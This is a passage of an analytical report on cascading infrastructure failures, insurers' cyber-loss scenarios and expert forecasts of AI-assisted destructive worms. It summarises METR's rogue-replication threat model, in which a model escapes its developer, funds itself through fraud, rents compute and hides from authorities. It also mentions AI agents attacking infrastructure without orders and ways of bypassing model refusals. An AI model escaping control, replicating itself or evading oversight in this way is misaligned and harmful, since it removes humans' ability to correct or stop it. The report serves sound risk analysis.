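Electricity divides among all available paths according to Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws. When a line fails, its current moves to other lines, and the next one to overload may be hundreds of miles away. A region cut off from the main grid can also keep running if it generates enough power of its own, whereas in the model it fails immediately. Operators sometimes deliberately split a grid into such regions to stop a cascade.

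In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern American grid. They removed up to ten nodes from an area, then calculated how many generators the remaining nodes could still reach through the network and how much demand went unmet once the current had rerouted and overloaded lines had disconnected. The correlation between the two was only 0.48, so access to generators explained less than a quarter of the variation in unmet demand. In many cases, the blackout was very large even though the average node could still reach more than 90 percent of the generators.

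Adding the physics therefore made the modeled grid less predictable but no safer. In areas with between 336 and 1,473 nodes each, removing ten random nodes caused an average blackout of 20 percent, and removing the ten that carried the most power caused one of 72 percent. A worm that disabled substations indiscriminately would be closer to the first case, while attackers who had studied the grid could aim for the second.

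A separate objection is that connections between networks can also help prevent failures. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) used data from the Polish grid, with 2,383 nodes, and paired it with a communication network of similar layout. A control centre used communication links to grid nodes to detect overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand before the lines failed. The study varied the share of grid nodes that had a link and ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, with 5 percent of the nodes failing at random.

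The result depended on what happened when one side of a link failed:

| Version | Assumption | Effect of more links |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Communication equipment has reliable batteries and survives a blackout | Safer |
| Non-ideal | Communication equipment may fail when its area loses power | Safer |
| Vulnerable | A communication failure also immediately stops the generators and demand at that node | More dangerous |
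| Buldyrev's rules | Failures on either side spread to the other, and control has no benefit | More dangerous |

Korkali and colleagues call the vulnerable version extreme because engineers try to avoid such designs. Real systems include both kinds. The Polish wind and solar farms that attackers hit in December 2025 kept generating electricity after the grid operator lost contact with them, but Colonial shut down a working pipeline because its office computers were infected.

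The simulations also leave out the most important possibility for a worm, which is that an attacker takes over the control centre. Every simulated failure begins at random, and the control centre is always used to limit the damage. In Ukraine in 2015, attackers used the control system to switch off substations. More links would have protected the simulated Polish grid from accidents, but they would also let an intruder in the control centre reach more equipment.

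Other work suggests that an intermediate number of connections is safest. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, modelled two networks that could take on some of each other's excess load. Adding some connections cut the chance of a large cascade in one network by 70 percent, but adding too many raised it again. In each of Korkali and colleagues' models, by contrast, the safest grid had either no communication links or as many as possible.

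### The defenders' reply

Valdez and colleagues, including two of the original model's creators, Sergey Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin, accept the main objection. They write in their review that the model "cannot be directly applied" to power grids and their control systems, and that the original paper mentioned these only as an illustration. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's 2009 version, which called the implications for designing robust networks "dramatic".

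They argue more convincingly that a simple model can isolate one mechanism, in this case failures passing back and forth, and show that it is enough to turn a gradual decline into a sudden one. An engineer's simulation of one grid, by contrast, needs so many technical details that it may be impossible to tell which of them caused a collapse. This is a good reason to study the simple model, but it doesn't make the 61 percent threshold an estimate for any real system.

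In later versions, the threshold can change easily. If enough nodes can work without a partner, for example because they have batteries, the collapse becomes gradual again. But batteries run down, as they did in Spain and Portugal's mobile networks during the 2025 blackout, so a node may lose its independence within hours. In networks laid out like a map, where a node may depend on another far away, even a small share of dependent nodes can make the collapse sudden. In some of these models, destroying everything within a certain radius brings down the whole network, however large it is.

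The more realistic models also could not have produced the runaway rise in voltage that blacked out Spain in 2025. Hines et al. and Korkali et al. both used a standard simplification that keeps voltage at its normal level, and in both models the cascade spreads through overloaded lines.

In another kind of model, which fits some recent failures better, each node can carry somewhat more than its usual load, and when one fails, its load moves to others. Suppose that identical servers share their work equally and each can handle 25 percent more than usual. The group can lose a fifth of its servers, but if it loses any more, all the rest overload. Microsoft's email servers failed in a similar way when the work of frozen servers moved to the remaining ones and froze those too.

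Even in overload models, the predicted sizes of blackouts depend on how many overloaded lines researchers remove at a time. Valdez and colleagues report that removing one line at a time and then recalculating the flows produces blackouts of all sizes, with large ones less common. If all the overloaded lines are removed at once, blackouts tend to be either small or enormous. Records of real blackouts look more like the first pattern.

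### Three disasters that insurers have priced

Insurers need to know how many customers might claim at once. In their loss scenarios, they assume an attack has succeeded and estimate the damage. The London insurance market Lloyd's and Cambridge University's Centre for Risk Studies have worked together on three of the best-known scenarios.

| Scenario | Whose loss | Estimated loss | Compared with NotPetya's roughly $10 billion |
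|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid attack, 2015 | United States | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | 24 to over 100 times |
| Email worm, 2019 | World | $85 billion to $193 billion | 9 to 19 times |
| Payment system attack, 2023 | World, over five years | $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion | 220 to 1,600 times |

*Business Blackout* (Lloyd's, 2015) describes a scenario in which hackers cut power to 93 million people in 15 American states and Washington, DC. Ports close and electric water pumps stop. According to Infrastructure Security Today (2015), the attackers need to damage only 50 of the region's nearly 700 generators. The scenario's loss is at least $2,600 for each person who loses power, compared with about €35 per person in Spanish employers' estimate for the 2025 blackout. The difference is plausible if damaged generators keep the power off for weeks, since Spain's equipment was largely unharmed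 and power was back within a day.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Lloyd's Business Blackout* (2015) calls a cyberattack on the U.S. power grid improbable but technically possible, and puts insured losses at $71.1 billion in the most extreme version. Lincoln Daily News' *Cyber attack on U.S. power grid could cost economy $1 trillion* reports that the study placed the scenario within the once-in-200-years probability for which insurers should prepare. There was no record of similar attacks from which to calculate that frequency. The 11 years since 2015 are also too short to test the estimate well, because an attack that happened once every 200 years on average would have a 95 percent chance of not occurring in that time.

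The second scenario, *Bashe attack* (2019), is the closest to the worms described earlier. It comes from CyRiM, a research project led by Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. In the scenario, a criminal group releases a worm that spreads by email, encrypts the files on every computer it can reach in a company's network, and demands $700 per computer. Its programmers have learned from the 2017 attacks, so it has no off switch like WannaCry's and its payment system works. The worm encrypts nearly 30 million devices within 24 hours.

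CyRiM describes three versions of its worm scenario. In the mildest, the worm runs on one operating system, used by 43 percent of the world's devices, and infects more than 250,000 companies. In the second, it runs on two systems, which together cover 97 percent of devices, and infects roughly twice as many companies. In the most severe, it infects about 35 percent more companies than in the second and deletes their backups.

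| Region | Mildest | Second | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $46 billion | $77 billion | $89 billion |
| Europe | $30 billion | $61 billion | $76 billion |
| Asia | $6 billion | $14 billion | $19 billion |
| Rest of the world | $3 billion | $7 billion | $9 billion |
| Total | $85 billion | $159 billion | $193 billion |

The researchers based the infection rates on malware from 1988 to 2018 and on experts' judgement, and scored each industry's vulnerability. In the mildest version, the worm infects between 1 and 9 percent of companies, depending on their size and industry. It reaches from almost none to over 40 percent of the devices inside an infected company. An AI worm that could find several ways into the same network might exceed both rates, but there is no record of such a worm from which to estimate by how much.

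Cleaning up 30 million devices at the assumed $350 each would cost about $10.5 billion, so most of the $85 billion must come from other losses, mainly lost business. For example, shops can't take payments and factories lose track of their stock.

CyRiM's loss estimate for the most severe version looks low. If losses rose only in proportion to the number of infected companies, a 35 percent increase in infections would raise them from $159 billion to about $215 billion, before counting deleted backups. CyRiM also excludes public institutions, although its own account of WannaCry includes £92 million of damage to Britain's National Health Service. In the mildest version, the worm infects only 2 to 4 percent of utilities, so the scenario is mostly a disaster for ordinary businesses, not a failure of essential services.

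The third scenario is an attack on a major financial payment system. Lloyd's puts the loss to the world economy at $3.5 trillion over five years. Carrier Management (2023) reports that the United States would lose $1.1 trillion of this and China $470 billion. The world total averages $700 billion a year, or roughly 0.7 percent of global output.

The $3.5 trillion is a weighted average of the losses at three levels of severity, which range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion according to Infosecurity Magazine. Because the average is so close to the lowest figure, the most severe level can have a weight of no more than about 9 percent. These weights apply only if the attack happens, so they don't indicate how likely it is. Lloyd's *Research methodology* describes the scenarios as having low likelihood and high impact.

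The estimates of $3.5 trillion for the payment attack and $193 billion for the most severe email worm measure different losses, so the attack isn't necessarily 18 times as bad. In 2023 the researchers compared the world's output over the five years after the payment attack with what it would otherwise have been. CyRiM added up companies' losses from the worm, such as missed sales and the cost of recovery. A slow economic recovery can make the lost output very large even if the payment system itself is soon working again.

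### Comparing the estimates with real losses

In CyRiM's mildest version, losses come to about $2,800 per infected device. The CrowdStrike failure cost about $640 per affected computer, if the $5.4 billion lost by the largest American companies is divided by all 8.5 million computers, but this figure is too low because it leaves out everyone else's losses. NotPetya cost about $15,000 per infection at Halstead and Righetti's upper estimate.

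Thirty million infections would cost $19 billion at the CrowdStrike outage's loss per machine and about $450 billion at NotPetya's. CyRiM's figure is between the two, which is reasonable because its worm does more damage than CrowdStrike's faulty update, but the criminals will unlock the files for a fee. Still, the choice of precedent changes the total by a factor of more than 20, and estimates of the precedents' losses are also uncertain. CyRiM cites a loss of $8 billion from WannaCry, eight times Halstead and Righetti's estimate.

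CyRiM's estimate of losses at companies outside the infected networks is also weak. CyRiM expects indirect losses in banking and finance to be about as large as direct losses. Crosignani and colleagues found that indirect losses from NotPetya were four times the direct losses. If that ratio applied to the email worm, CyRiM's totals would be much too low, though the industries differ and the ratio itself may be too high.

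Insurers also have a reason to publicise large losses that customers haven't insured. CyRiM, which insurance companies help to fund, calls the growth of the cyber insurance market "both necessary and inevitable". But an insurer that believed its own exaggeration would hold back too much capital or charge more than its competitors, so insurers also have a reason not to overestimate. By these estimates, insurance would not cover most of the loss from a disaster. In CyRiM's scenario it covers between 9 and 14 percent. Premiums for the whole cyber insurance market were about $9.2 billion in 2022, according to Carrier Management, which is less than 0.3 percent of the $3.5 trillion loss in the payment scenario.

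The scenarios estimate the losses from a successful attack, but they can't show that an attack would succeed. CyRiM assumes that the worm copies itself and reaches millions of machines, and *Business Blackout* assumes that hackers can damage 50 generators. An insurer can use the estimates to check whether it could pay the claims, but calculating the expected loss also requires the probability of the attack. For a $243 billion blackout, the expected loss is about $1.2 billion a year if the annual chance is 1 in 200, but about $12 million if it is 1 in 20,000.

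The loss scenarios and the network models also differ in how damage grows with the size of an attack. Between CyRiM's first two versions, the number of infected companies roughly doubles and the loss rises by 87 percent, so damage is almost proportional to the number of companies infected. In Buldyrev's model, 37 percent of the nodes survive an accident that initially destroys 38 percent of them, but none survive if it destroys 40 percent. If real infrastructure has a threshold like that, losses beyond it would be far larger than CyRiM's method implies, and past disasters would give little warning because all of them would have stopped short of it. The CrowdStrike update, for example, disabled less than 1 percent of Windows computers. To find out whether such a threshold exists, researchers would need data on which real systems depend on which others, and Valdez and colleagues name the lack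 of such data as one of the field's main problems.

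## Researchers' scenarios and expert estimates of the risk

Insurers' loss scenarios assume that an attack has already succeeded. Estimating how likely that is requires explaining who would launch the attack and how it would spread. Researchers have tried to do this with written scenarios, a crisis exercise and a survey.

### A virus, a population of fraudsters and a crisis exercise

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) sort possible AI disasters by how capable the AI is. They argue that different disasters dominate at each level, and that some don't require an AI smarter than people. One example is a computer virus that uses narrow AI (AI that is good at a limited kind of task) to take over or damage the machines people depend on.

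For such a virus to cause a global catastrophe, narrow AI must be enough to spread it to a very large number of devices. Many of those must be devices that can hurt people, such as cars or chemical plants rather than television boxes. The harm must also happen in most places before people start unplugging the devices.

The Toronto worm gives some support to the idea that a virus needs only limited AI to spread. Such a virus could strike everywhere at once if it waited for a set date, as Cohen imagined in the 1980s. The scenario is weakest in its assumption that there are enough dangerous devices to attack. Even the attackers who stopped a turbine at a Polish heating plant didn't leave any customers without heat.

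"Global catastrophe" is also a very high bar. In a 2008 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Milan Ćirković suggested that $10 trillion of losses or 10 million deaths would clearly qualify, and that $10 billion or 10,000 deaths would not. To reach $10 trillion, a worm would have to do about a thousand times as much damage as NotPetya. Turchin and Denkenberger show that the virus belongs on a list of risks to worry about, but their classification doesn't show how likely it is.

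METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes AI agents that spread by paying for computers instead of breaking into them. The argument has five steps:

1. A capable model escapes its developer's control, for example because someone steals or publishes its weights.
2. Copies of the model earn money, perhaps through online fraud.
3. They spend the money on computing power and run more copies.
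4. They hide well enough that the authorities can't shut most of them down.
5. Their numbers grow until they can do serious harm.

METR's researchers found no decisive barrier to the spread of self-replicating AI agents. They calculated that the agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5 percent of the market for scams in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment. To get computing power, the agents could use shell companies to pass identity checks, or buy gaming graphics cards from ordinary shops.

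Patching wouldn't stop agents like these, because they rent machines instead of breaking into them. But their income limits their numbers. Renting a machine for Qwen3.6-27B, the small model from Palisade's copying test, costs one or two dollars an hour, so $200 million a year would keep between 11,000 and 23,000 copies running. That could be a serious crime problem, but it isn't obviously a catastrophe. Human criminals can run the same models and would compete for the same victims.

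In Robot Insurgency (2025), an exercise run by the American research organisation RAND, participants played senior American officials responding to cyberattacks on infrastructure. They did not know at first whether a foreign government, some other group or AI agents acting without orders were responsible, and their decisions depended heavily on who it was. Officials can't deter software by threatening retaliation, as they might with a government, and they might need help from the government they suspect to shut down rogue agents.

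RAND recommended preparing for such incidents by speeding up technical analysis, strengthening infrastructure and setting up communication channels. The exercise assumed the attack had happened, so it provides no evidence of how likely one is. Its emphasis on finding the culprit seems right, though. CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out what had happened at the Polish heating plant, and OpenAI noticed its own agents' attack on Hugging Face only after it was over.

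### The exploit that a worm needs

Halstead and Righetti addressed a narrower question, estimating how much more damage worms would do if AI helped people write them. They considered only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did.

Halstead and Righetti also assumed that the worm can't rewrite itself after release. In their scenario the AI helps the programmer, but the worm is ordinary software, so the study doesn't cover worms like the one in Toronto. They acknowledge that adaptive worms might become dangerous at a lower level of AI ability than they examined.

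The study centres on what they call an "elite exploit", which has to meet four conditions:

- It works without the victim clicking on or opening anything.
- It lets the attacker run any code on the machine from a distance.
- It gives at least an administrator's control of the machine.
- It works on more than 10 million systems.

EternalBlue met all four. NSA analysts reportedly took nearly a year to find the flaw and write the exploit. Brokers who resell exploits to governments pay $1 million to $7 million for one of this quality, and the price would collapse if ordinary hackers could make them.

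Halstead and Righetti also had Claude Opus 4.8 go through Google's list of zero-day exploits that attackers had used. The model counted about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025 alone. Nobody outside the study has checked that count, and the list misses any exploit its owner has kept secret.

The leak of EternalBlue in April 2017 was an accidental test of what happens when a powerful hacking tool becomes public. No major data-destroying worm had appeared for years, but two appeared within three months of the leak. A third worm, EternalRocks, used seven of the NSA's leaked tools but carried no destructive payload, and its author withdrew it after press coverage.

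The same episode is also evidence that a damaging worm takes more than an exploit. After the leak, EternalBlue was free to anyone, and there were far more amateurs than states, but no amateur is known to have released anything as damaging as WannaCry. Amateurs may have run out of time, since patches would have closed most of the opportunity within about three months. But even North Korea's programmers made serious mistakes, so the rest of the work can't be easy. An AI that produced exploits but couldn't help with the rest of the worm would remove only part of the obstacle, though such an AI is hard to imagine because both tasks are programming.

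### Capability, willingness and damage

Halstead and Righetti's model sorts attackers into five classes, from hobbyists with a budget of $1,000 to the most capable states. For each class, they multiply the chance that it can build a destructive worm by the chance that at least one member would release it within a year. If that product is p for a given class, the chance of at least one attack is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)·(1 − p₂)·…·(1 − p₅)

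The researchers multiply P, the probability of an attack during the year, by the damage it would cause to get the expected damage for the year. For example, a 20 percent chance of a $10 billion attack gives $2 billion. They count only the first attack because it might inspire imitators or lead defenders to improve their security, and the researchers saw no good way to model either effect.

The estimates of willingness show how little anyone knows about some of these attackers. The table gives estimates of the chance that at least one member of each class of attacker would release such a worm within a year if it could. Halstead and Righetti surveyed the experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, with the Forecasting Research Institute.

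| Attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professional working alone | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Team of ten | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State such as North Korea or Iran | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State such as the US, China or Russia | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Everyone agrees that lone hackers pose a risk, because there are so many of them. The survey's respondents estimate that between 10,000 and 100,000 professionals work alone, and it would be surprising if none of them wanted to cause chaos.

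Estimates differ most for teams of ten, which include criminal gangs and some terrorist groups. Halstead and Righetti give them 4 percent because no such team has ever released a worm intended to cause broad destruction, and a gang that causes an international incident can lose its home government's protection. Russia rarely prosecutes hackers who attack foreigners, but it arrested members of the group behind the Colonial Pipeline attack after the United States complained. The superforecasters' estimate of 90 percent would make sense if they were thinking of terrorists, or of the large number of teams, which respondents put at between 100 and 1,000.

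Here is one line of the calculation. Suppose AI lets a quarter of lone professionals build elite exploits, and the other steps stay as hard as they are now. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that a lone professional could complete those other steps at 8 percent, and the chance that at least one would be willing at 85 percent. With the lowest damage in their range, the expected damage from this class is

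0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85 × $10 billion = $170 million a year

Their estimates are very uncertain. They allow 1 to 20 percent for the other steps, 70 to 100 percent for willingness and $10 billion to $150 billion for damage. The result ranges from about $18 million with every number at its lowest to $7.5 billion, more than 400 times as much, with every number at its highest. The full model also includes AI help for the other classes, and gives an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

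In the model, everyone in a class is equally capable, a flaw that matters most for the lone hackers. The figure of 8 percent is therefore the chance that all of them can do the work; otherwise none can. In reality some hackers are better than others. If 50 lone professionals are willing to release a worm, the chance that they can is 0.25 × 0.08, or 2 percent, on the model's assumption. But if each of the 50 independently has a 2 percent chance of being able to, the chance that at least one can is 64 percent. Halstead and Righetti say in a footnote that they should probably have included the number of attackers as a separate quantity. Leaving it out could make their estimate for amateurs much too low.

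When the experts' median survey answers about today's attackers are put into the formula, they give a 38 percent chance of a destructive worm each year. The superforecasters' answers give 26 percent, and Halstead and Righetti's own numbers give 4 percent.

No major worm of this kind appeared in the eight years from 2018 to 2025. If the annual probability were 38 percent, as the experts estimated, the chance of such a gap would be only about 2 percent. It would be 9 percent at an annual probability of 26 percent, and 71 percent at 4 percent. Most of the experts' 38 percent comes from the chance that the United States, China, Russia or a comparable power would release a worm. They probably overestimated how willing states are to do this, although combining medians can introduce error and attackers may be more capable now than in 2018.

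### What the respondents expected

Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people to take the survey. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts answered, though two of the experts answered only a shorter version. In December and January, 13 superforecasters and only 4 experts answered. The estimates of willingness and capability come from this smaller group. The median of four answers is the midpoint between the middle two, so one changed answer can move it a lot.

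The researchers surveyed experts they could easily reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the study. The experts read a 16-page summary that left out the researchers' own estimates, and they had no chance to discuss their answers with one another.

In the first round, Halstead and Righetti asked people to imagine a study at the end of 2025 showing that AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers build elite exploits in three months of full-time work. The scenario assumes by default that the developer has published the model's weights and that the model refuses no requests. The table compares the median answers for 2026 with and without that advance.

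| | Experts, without | Experts, with | Superforecasters, without | Superforecasters, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage | About 12% | 41% | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-destroying worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Both groups' estimates of the chance of a $10 billion worm roughly tripled, and their estimates of expected damage rose two- to fivefold. As of late November 2026, no worm on that scale is known to have struck. This isn't evidence for or against the estimates, since even the experts thought such a worm unlikely without the advance in AI.

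The dollar figures deserve much less trust than the ratios. Two worms since 2009 have cost over $1 billion, and their combined damage averages less than $1 billion a year. The respondents' starting points of $10 billion and $15 billion are at least ten times that, and Halstead and Righetti themselves call them implausible. When they converted the probabilities respondents gave for a $10 billion worm into expected damage from the first such attack, they got only about $1 billion a year for the superforecasters and $2.4 billion for the experts.

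Part of the gap probably comes from very unlikely disasters. Even without better AI, the median superforecaster gave a 0.1 percent chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026. That chance alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected damage. People are bad at telling one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, and here that difference could change the expected damage by several billion dollars a year.

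Respondents also estimated when AI would reach the level described. The median was 2032 for experts and 2030 for superforecasters in the study's results section, but 2031 and 2029 in its summary. Both sets of forecasts already look slow. They predate Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026. Mythos produced 181 working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, whereas an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. In another test, Mythos wrote trial exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch.

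All of these results come from Anthropic, whose experts had far more computing power than a lone hacker would. None of the exploits it described met all four of Halstead and Righetti's conditions. One came close, giving complete control over a server without the user clicking anything, but it worked on FreeBSD, an operating system with too few users. Halstead and Righetti don't think the level has been reached, because the public can't get Mythos without strong safeguards. But they think it is hard to rule out that a freely available model as good as Mythos would reach it.

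### Reasons to expect less

Tom Johansmeyer, whose list of expensive worms Halstead and Righetti used, is one of the main sceptics about cyber catastrophe. In *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (2024), he argues that the damage from a cyberattack is mostly reversible. An earthquake destroys buildings that take years to replace, but an attack on software usually leaves buildings, machinery and staff in place, so service can return once somebody restores the data and fixes the flaw. The same repair will often work on a million computers, whereas builders have to rebuild each house separately.

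Johansmeyer put the total cost of all 21 cyber catastrophes since 1998 at about $310 billion, adjusted for inflation. That is less than the $320 billion that the insurer Munich Re estimated natural disasters cost in 2024 alone. He deliberately used the highest published estimate for each attack, to show that the total is modest even then. Halstead and Righetti think the early figures are substantial overestimates, which would strengthen his case.

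The electricity cuts in Ukraine and the CrowdStrike failure fit Johansmeyer's argument well, since most services came back within hours or days. NotPetya fits less well. Maersk was lucky that one copy of its network records survived, and a worm that deleted every copy of a company's records would do permanent damage, as would one that caused deaths. A worm that kept finding new ways in would also interfere with repairs, and no worm in the past 25 years has done that. Johansmeyer's evidence makes a catastrophe from an ordinary worm look unlikely, but 21 cases are too few to support the "always" in his title.

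Varun Chandrasekaran, discussing Anthropic's experiments, argued that criminals will use AI for ordinary crime long before anyone releases an AI worm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar position in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025). It expected AI to make existing methods faster and more effective, but thought fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 because they would still need skilled people.

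The economics favour this view, because a criminal with a worm has to collect small ransoms from an enormous number of victims, and negotiating with each takes time. In 2025, North Korean hackers stole up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange, about 6,000 times what WannaCry's victims paid in ransom.

But this argument concerns people who want money, and the danger in the survey comes largely from people with other motives. Ordinary crime could also speed the development of worms, because criminals who pay for software that finds flaws, breaks in and installs itself on new machines are funding most of what a worm needs.

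The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, falls between the two camps. It found that AI was automating more and more parts of cyberattacks but could not yet carry out whole attacks without people, and that it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. It reported that experts disagreed widely about AI escaping human control altogether, and judged that systems at the time lacked the abilities to do so. The report came out in February, before Mythos and before Google found a system that turned new patches into attacks. Those two events soon made its description of what AI could do out of date, but they did not settle whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

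### Safeguards and a head start for defenders

Halstead and Righetti also asked their respondents about two alternatives to publishing a powerful model immediately. Under the first, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, trains the model to refuse requests for exploits and blocks attempts to get around the refusals. Under the second, the public can use only the restricted version for four months, while four large software companies and three organisations of vetted vulnerability researchers use an unrestricted one. The developer then publishes the weights.

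The median respondent in both groups thought that either policy would reduce the risk compared with immediate publication, but individual answers varied widely. Many expected safeguards to work mainly against amateurs. A state or a skilled gang could trick the model, or steal the weights, remove the refusals and sell exploits as a service. Blocking amateurs is still a considerable benefit, because they are the group most willing to cause indiscriminate damage. Safeguards also slow down honest researchers, since a request to test a program for flaws looks much the same whoever sends it.

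The benefit lasts only until someone publishes an equally capable model that has no safeguards, or whose refusals are as easy to bypass as those of the open-weight models in Palisade's test.

Some respondents doubted that four months of early access is enough, because defenders have to protect a huge amount of software and can't fix everything at once. Others pointed out that publishing the weights afterwards gives attackers the model permanently.

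A four-month head start could be just about enough for defenders to protect popular software. Halstead and Righetti think 90 percent of users install a patch within three months, which would leave defenders at least one month to find a flaw and write the patch. No head start is long enough to protect a television box whose maker issues no updates.

Early access also helps attackers, because defenders who find hundreds of flaws have to publish hundreds of patches, and each patch reveals where a flaw was. An attacker with AI can now write an exploit within hours, while users take weeks to update. For this reason, Halstead and Righetti expect better AI to raise the risk from worms for the first two weeks to three months after its release. They expect defenders to start to gain after six to twelve months, as companies replace old programs with new ones that AI has checked before release.

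Anthropic tried a version of early access with Mythos, at first giving it to about 150 vetted organisations, far more than the seven in the survey question. A larger group can check more software, but it also has more employees who could leak what they find and more accounts that an attacker could steal.

### Reporting incidents

Governments have begun to require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. The EU already requires many essential services to send a first warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant cyberattack.

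Whether such deadlines are short enough depends on how fast the worm spreads. If the number of infected devices doubles every four days, it grows 13-fold in 15 days but by less than 70 percent in 72 hours. WannaCry infections doubled roughly every hour, so even a report within 24 hours would have arrived after the outbreak had been stopped.

A bigger problem is that a company can report only what it has noticed. Anthropic, for example, missed its own models' first break-in for months. If a worm ran on an open-weight model, the developer would see nothing. The first signs would appear at internet providers and in victims' homes and offices, which laws about AI companies mostly don't cover. A reporting rule for worms would need to include internet providers because they can see devices sending unusual traffic. Even so, the provider in the Mirai study missed most infections.

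Companies tend to dislike reporting rules because a report can lead to lawsuits and drive away customers. Confidential reports would partly address that objection, but other possible victims need to know how the worm gets in, so someone has to publish at least the technical details quickly.

### Turning off the internet

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three drastic options for countering an AI that had already spread across the world, when ordinary measures might not be enough: shutting down the internet, releasing other software to hunt the AI or crowd it out, and setting off nuclear weapons high above the Earth to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. He thought none of them was a dependable solution.

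An electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would wreck the power grids and communications that people were trying to save, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for an attack. Software released to hunt down the virus could clog networks, as the Welchia worm did when it removed the Blaster worm.

Turning off the internet is the least destructive of the three, but there is no central switch. Disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses would stop most people from browsing, but it would hardly affect a worm that scans numerical addresses, as Code Red did. Networks could also stop sharing information about which addresses they can reach, which would stop traffic between them. Egypt's government cut off most of the country this way in January 2011 by giving orders to a handful of providers, and kept it offline for five days. A worldwide shutdown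 would need the cooperation of tens of thousands of networks under nearly 200 governments.

Even a complete internet shutdown would only delay the worm. Copies on infected machines would keep running and could still spread inside a company's own network. Suppose infections double every four days when the internet is up, and that during a week without it the worm stops spreading and owners clean half of the infected machines. When the connection returned, the worm would need four days to get back to where it was, so the shutdown would delay it by 11 days in total. If nobody cleaned any machines, the delay would be seven days.

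Those days would help if defenders used them to patch the vulnerability the worm exploits, but most patches, and the instructions for installing them, arrive over the internet. Engineers would have to carry updates to machines by hand, as they did after the CrowdStrike failure, while card payments, cloud services and many telephone calls were not working. A long shutdown could itself be catastrophic.

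Smaller disconnections have a better record. Blocking one kind of traffic was enough to contain Slammer, and quarantined customers in the Mirai trial could still reach a short list of approved websites. The same approach could work on a larger scale if providers agreed before an outbreak on a list of update servers and emergency services to keep reachable. They would have to protect those servers especially well, because a worm could still reach them.
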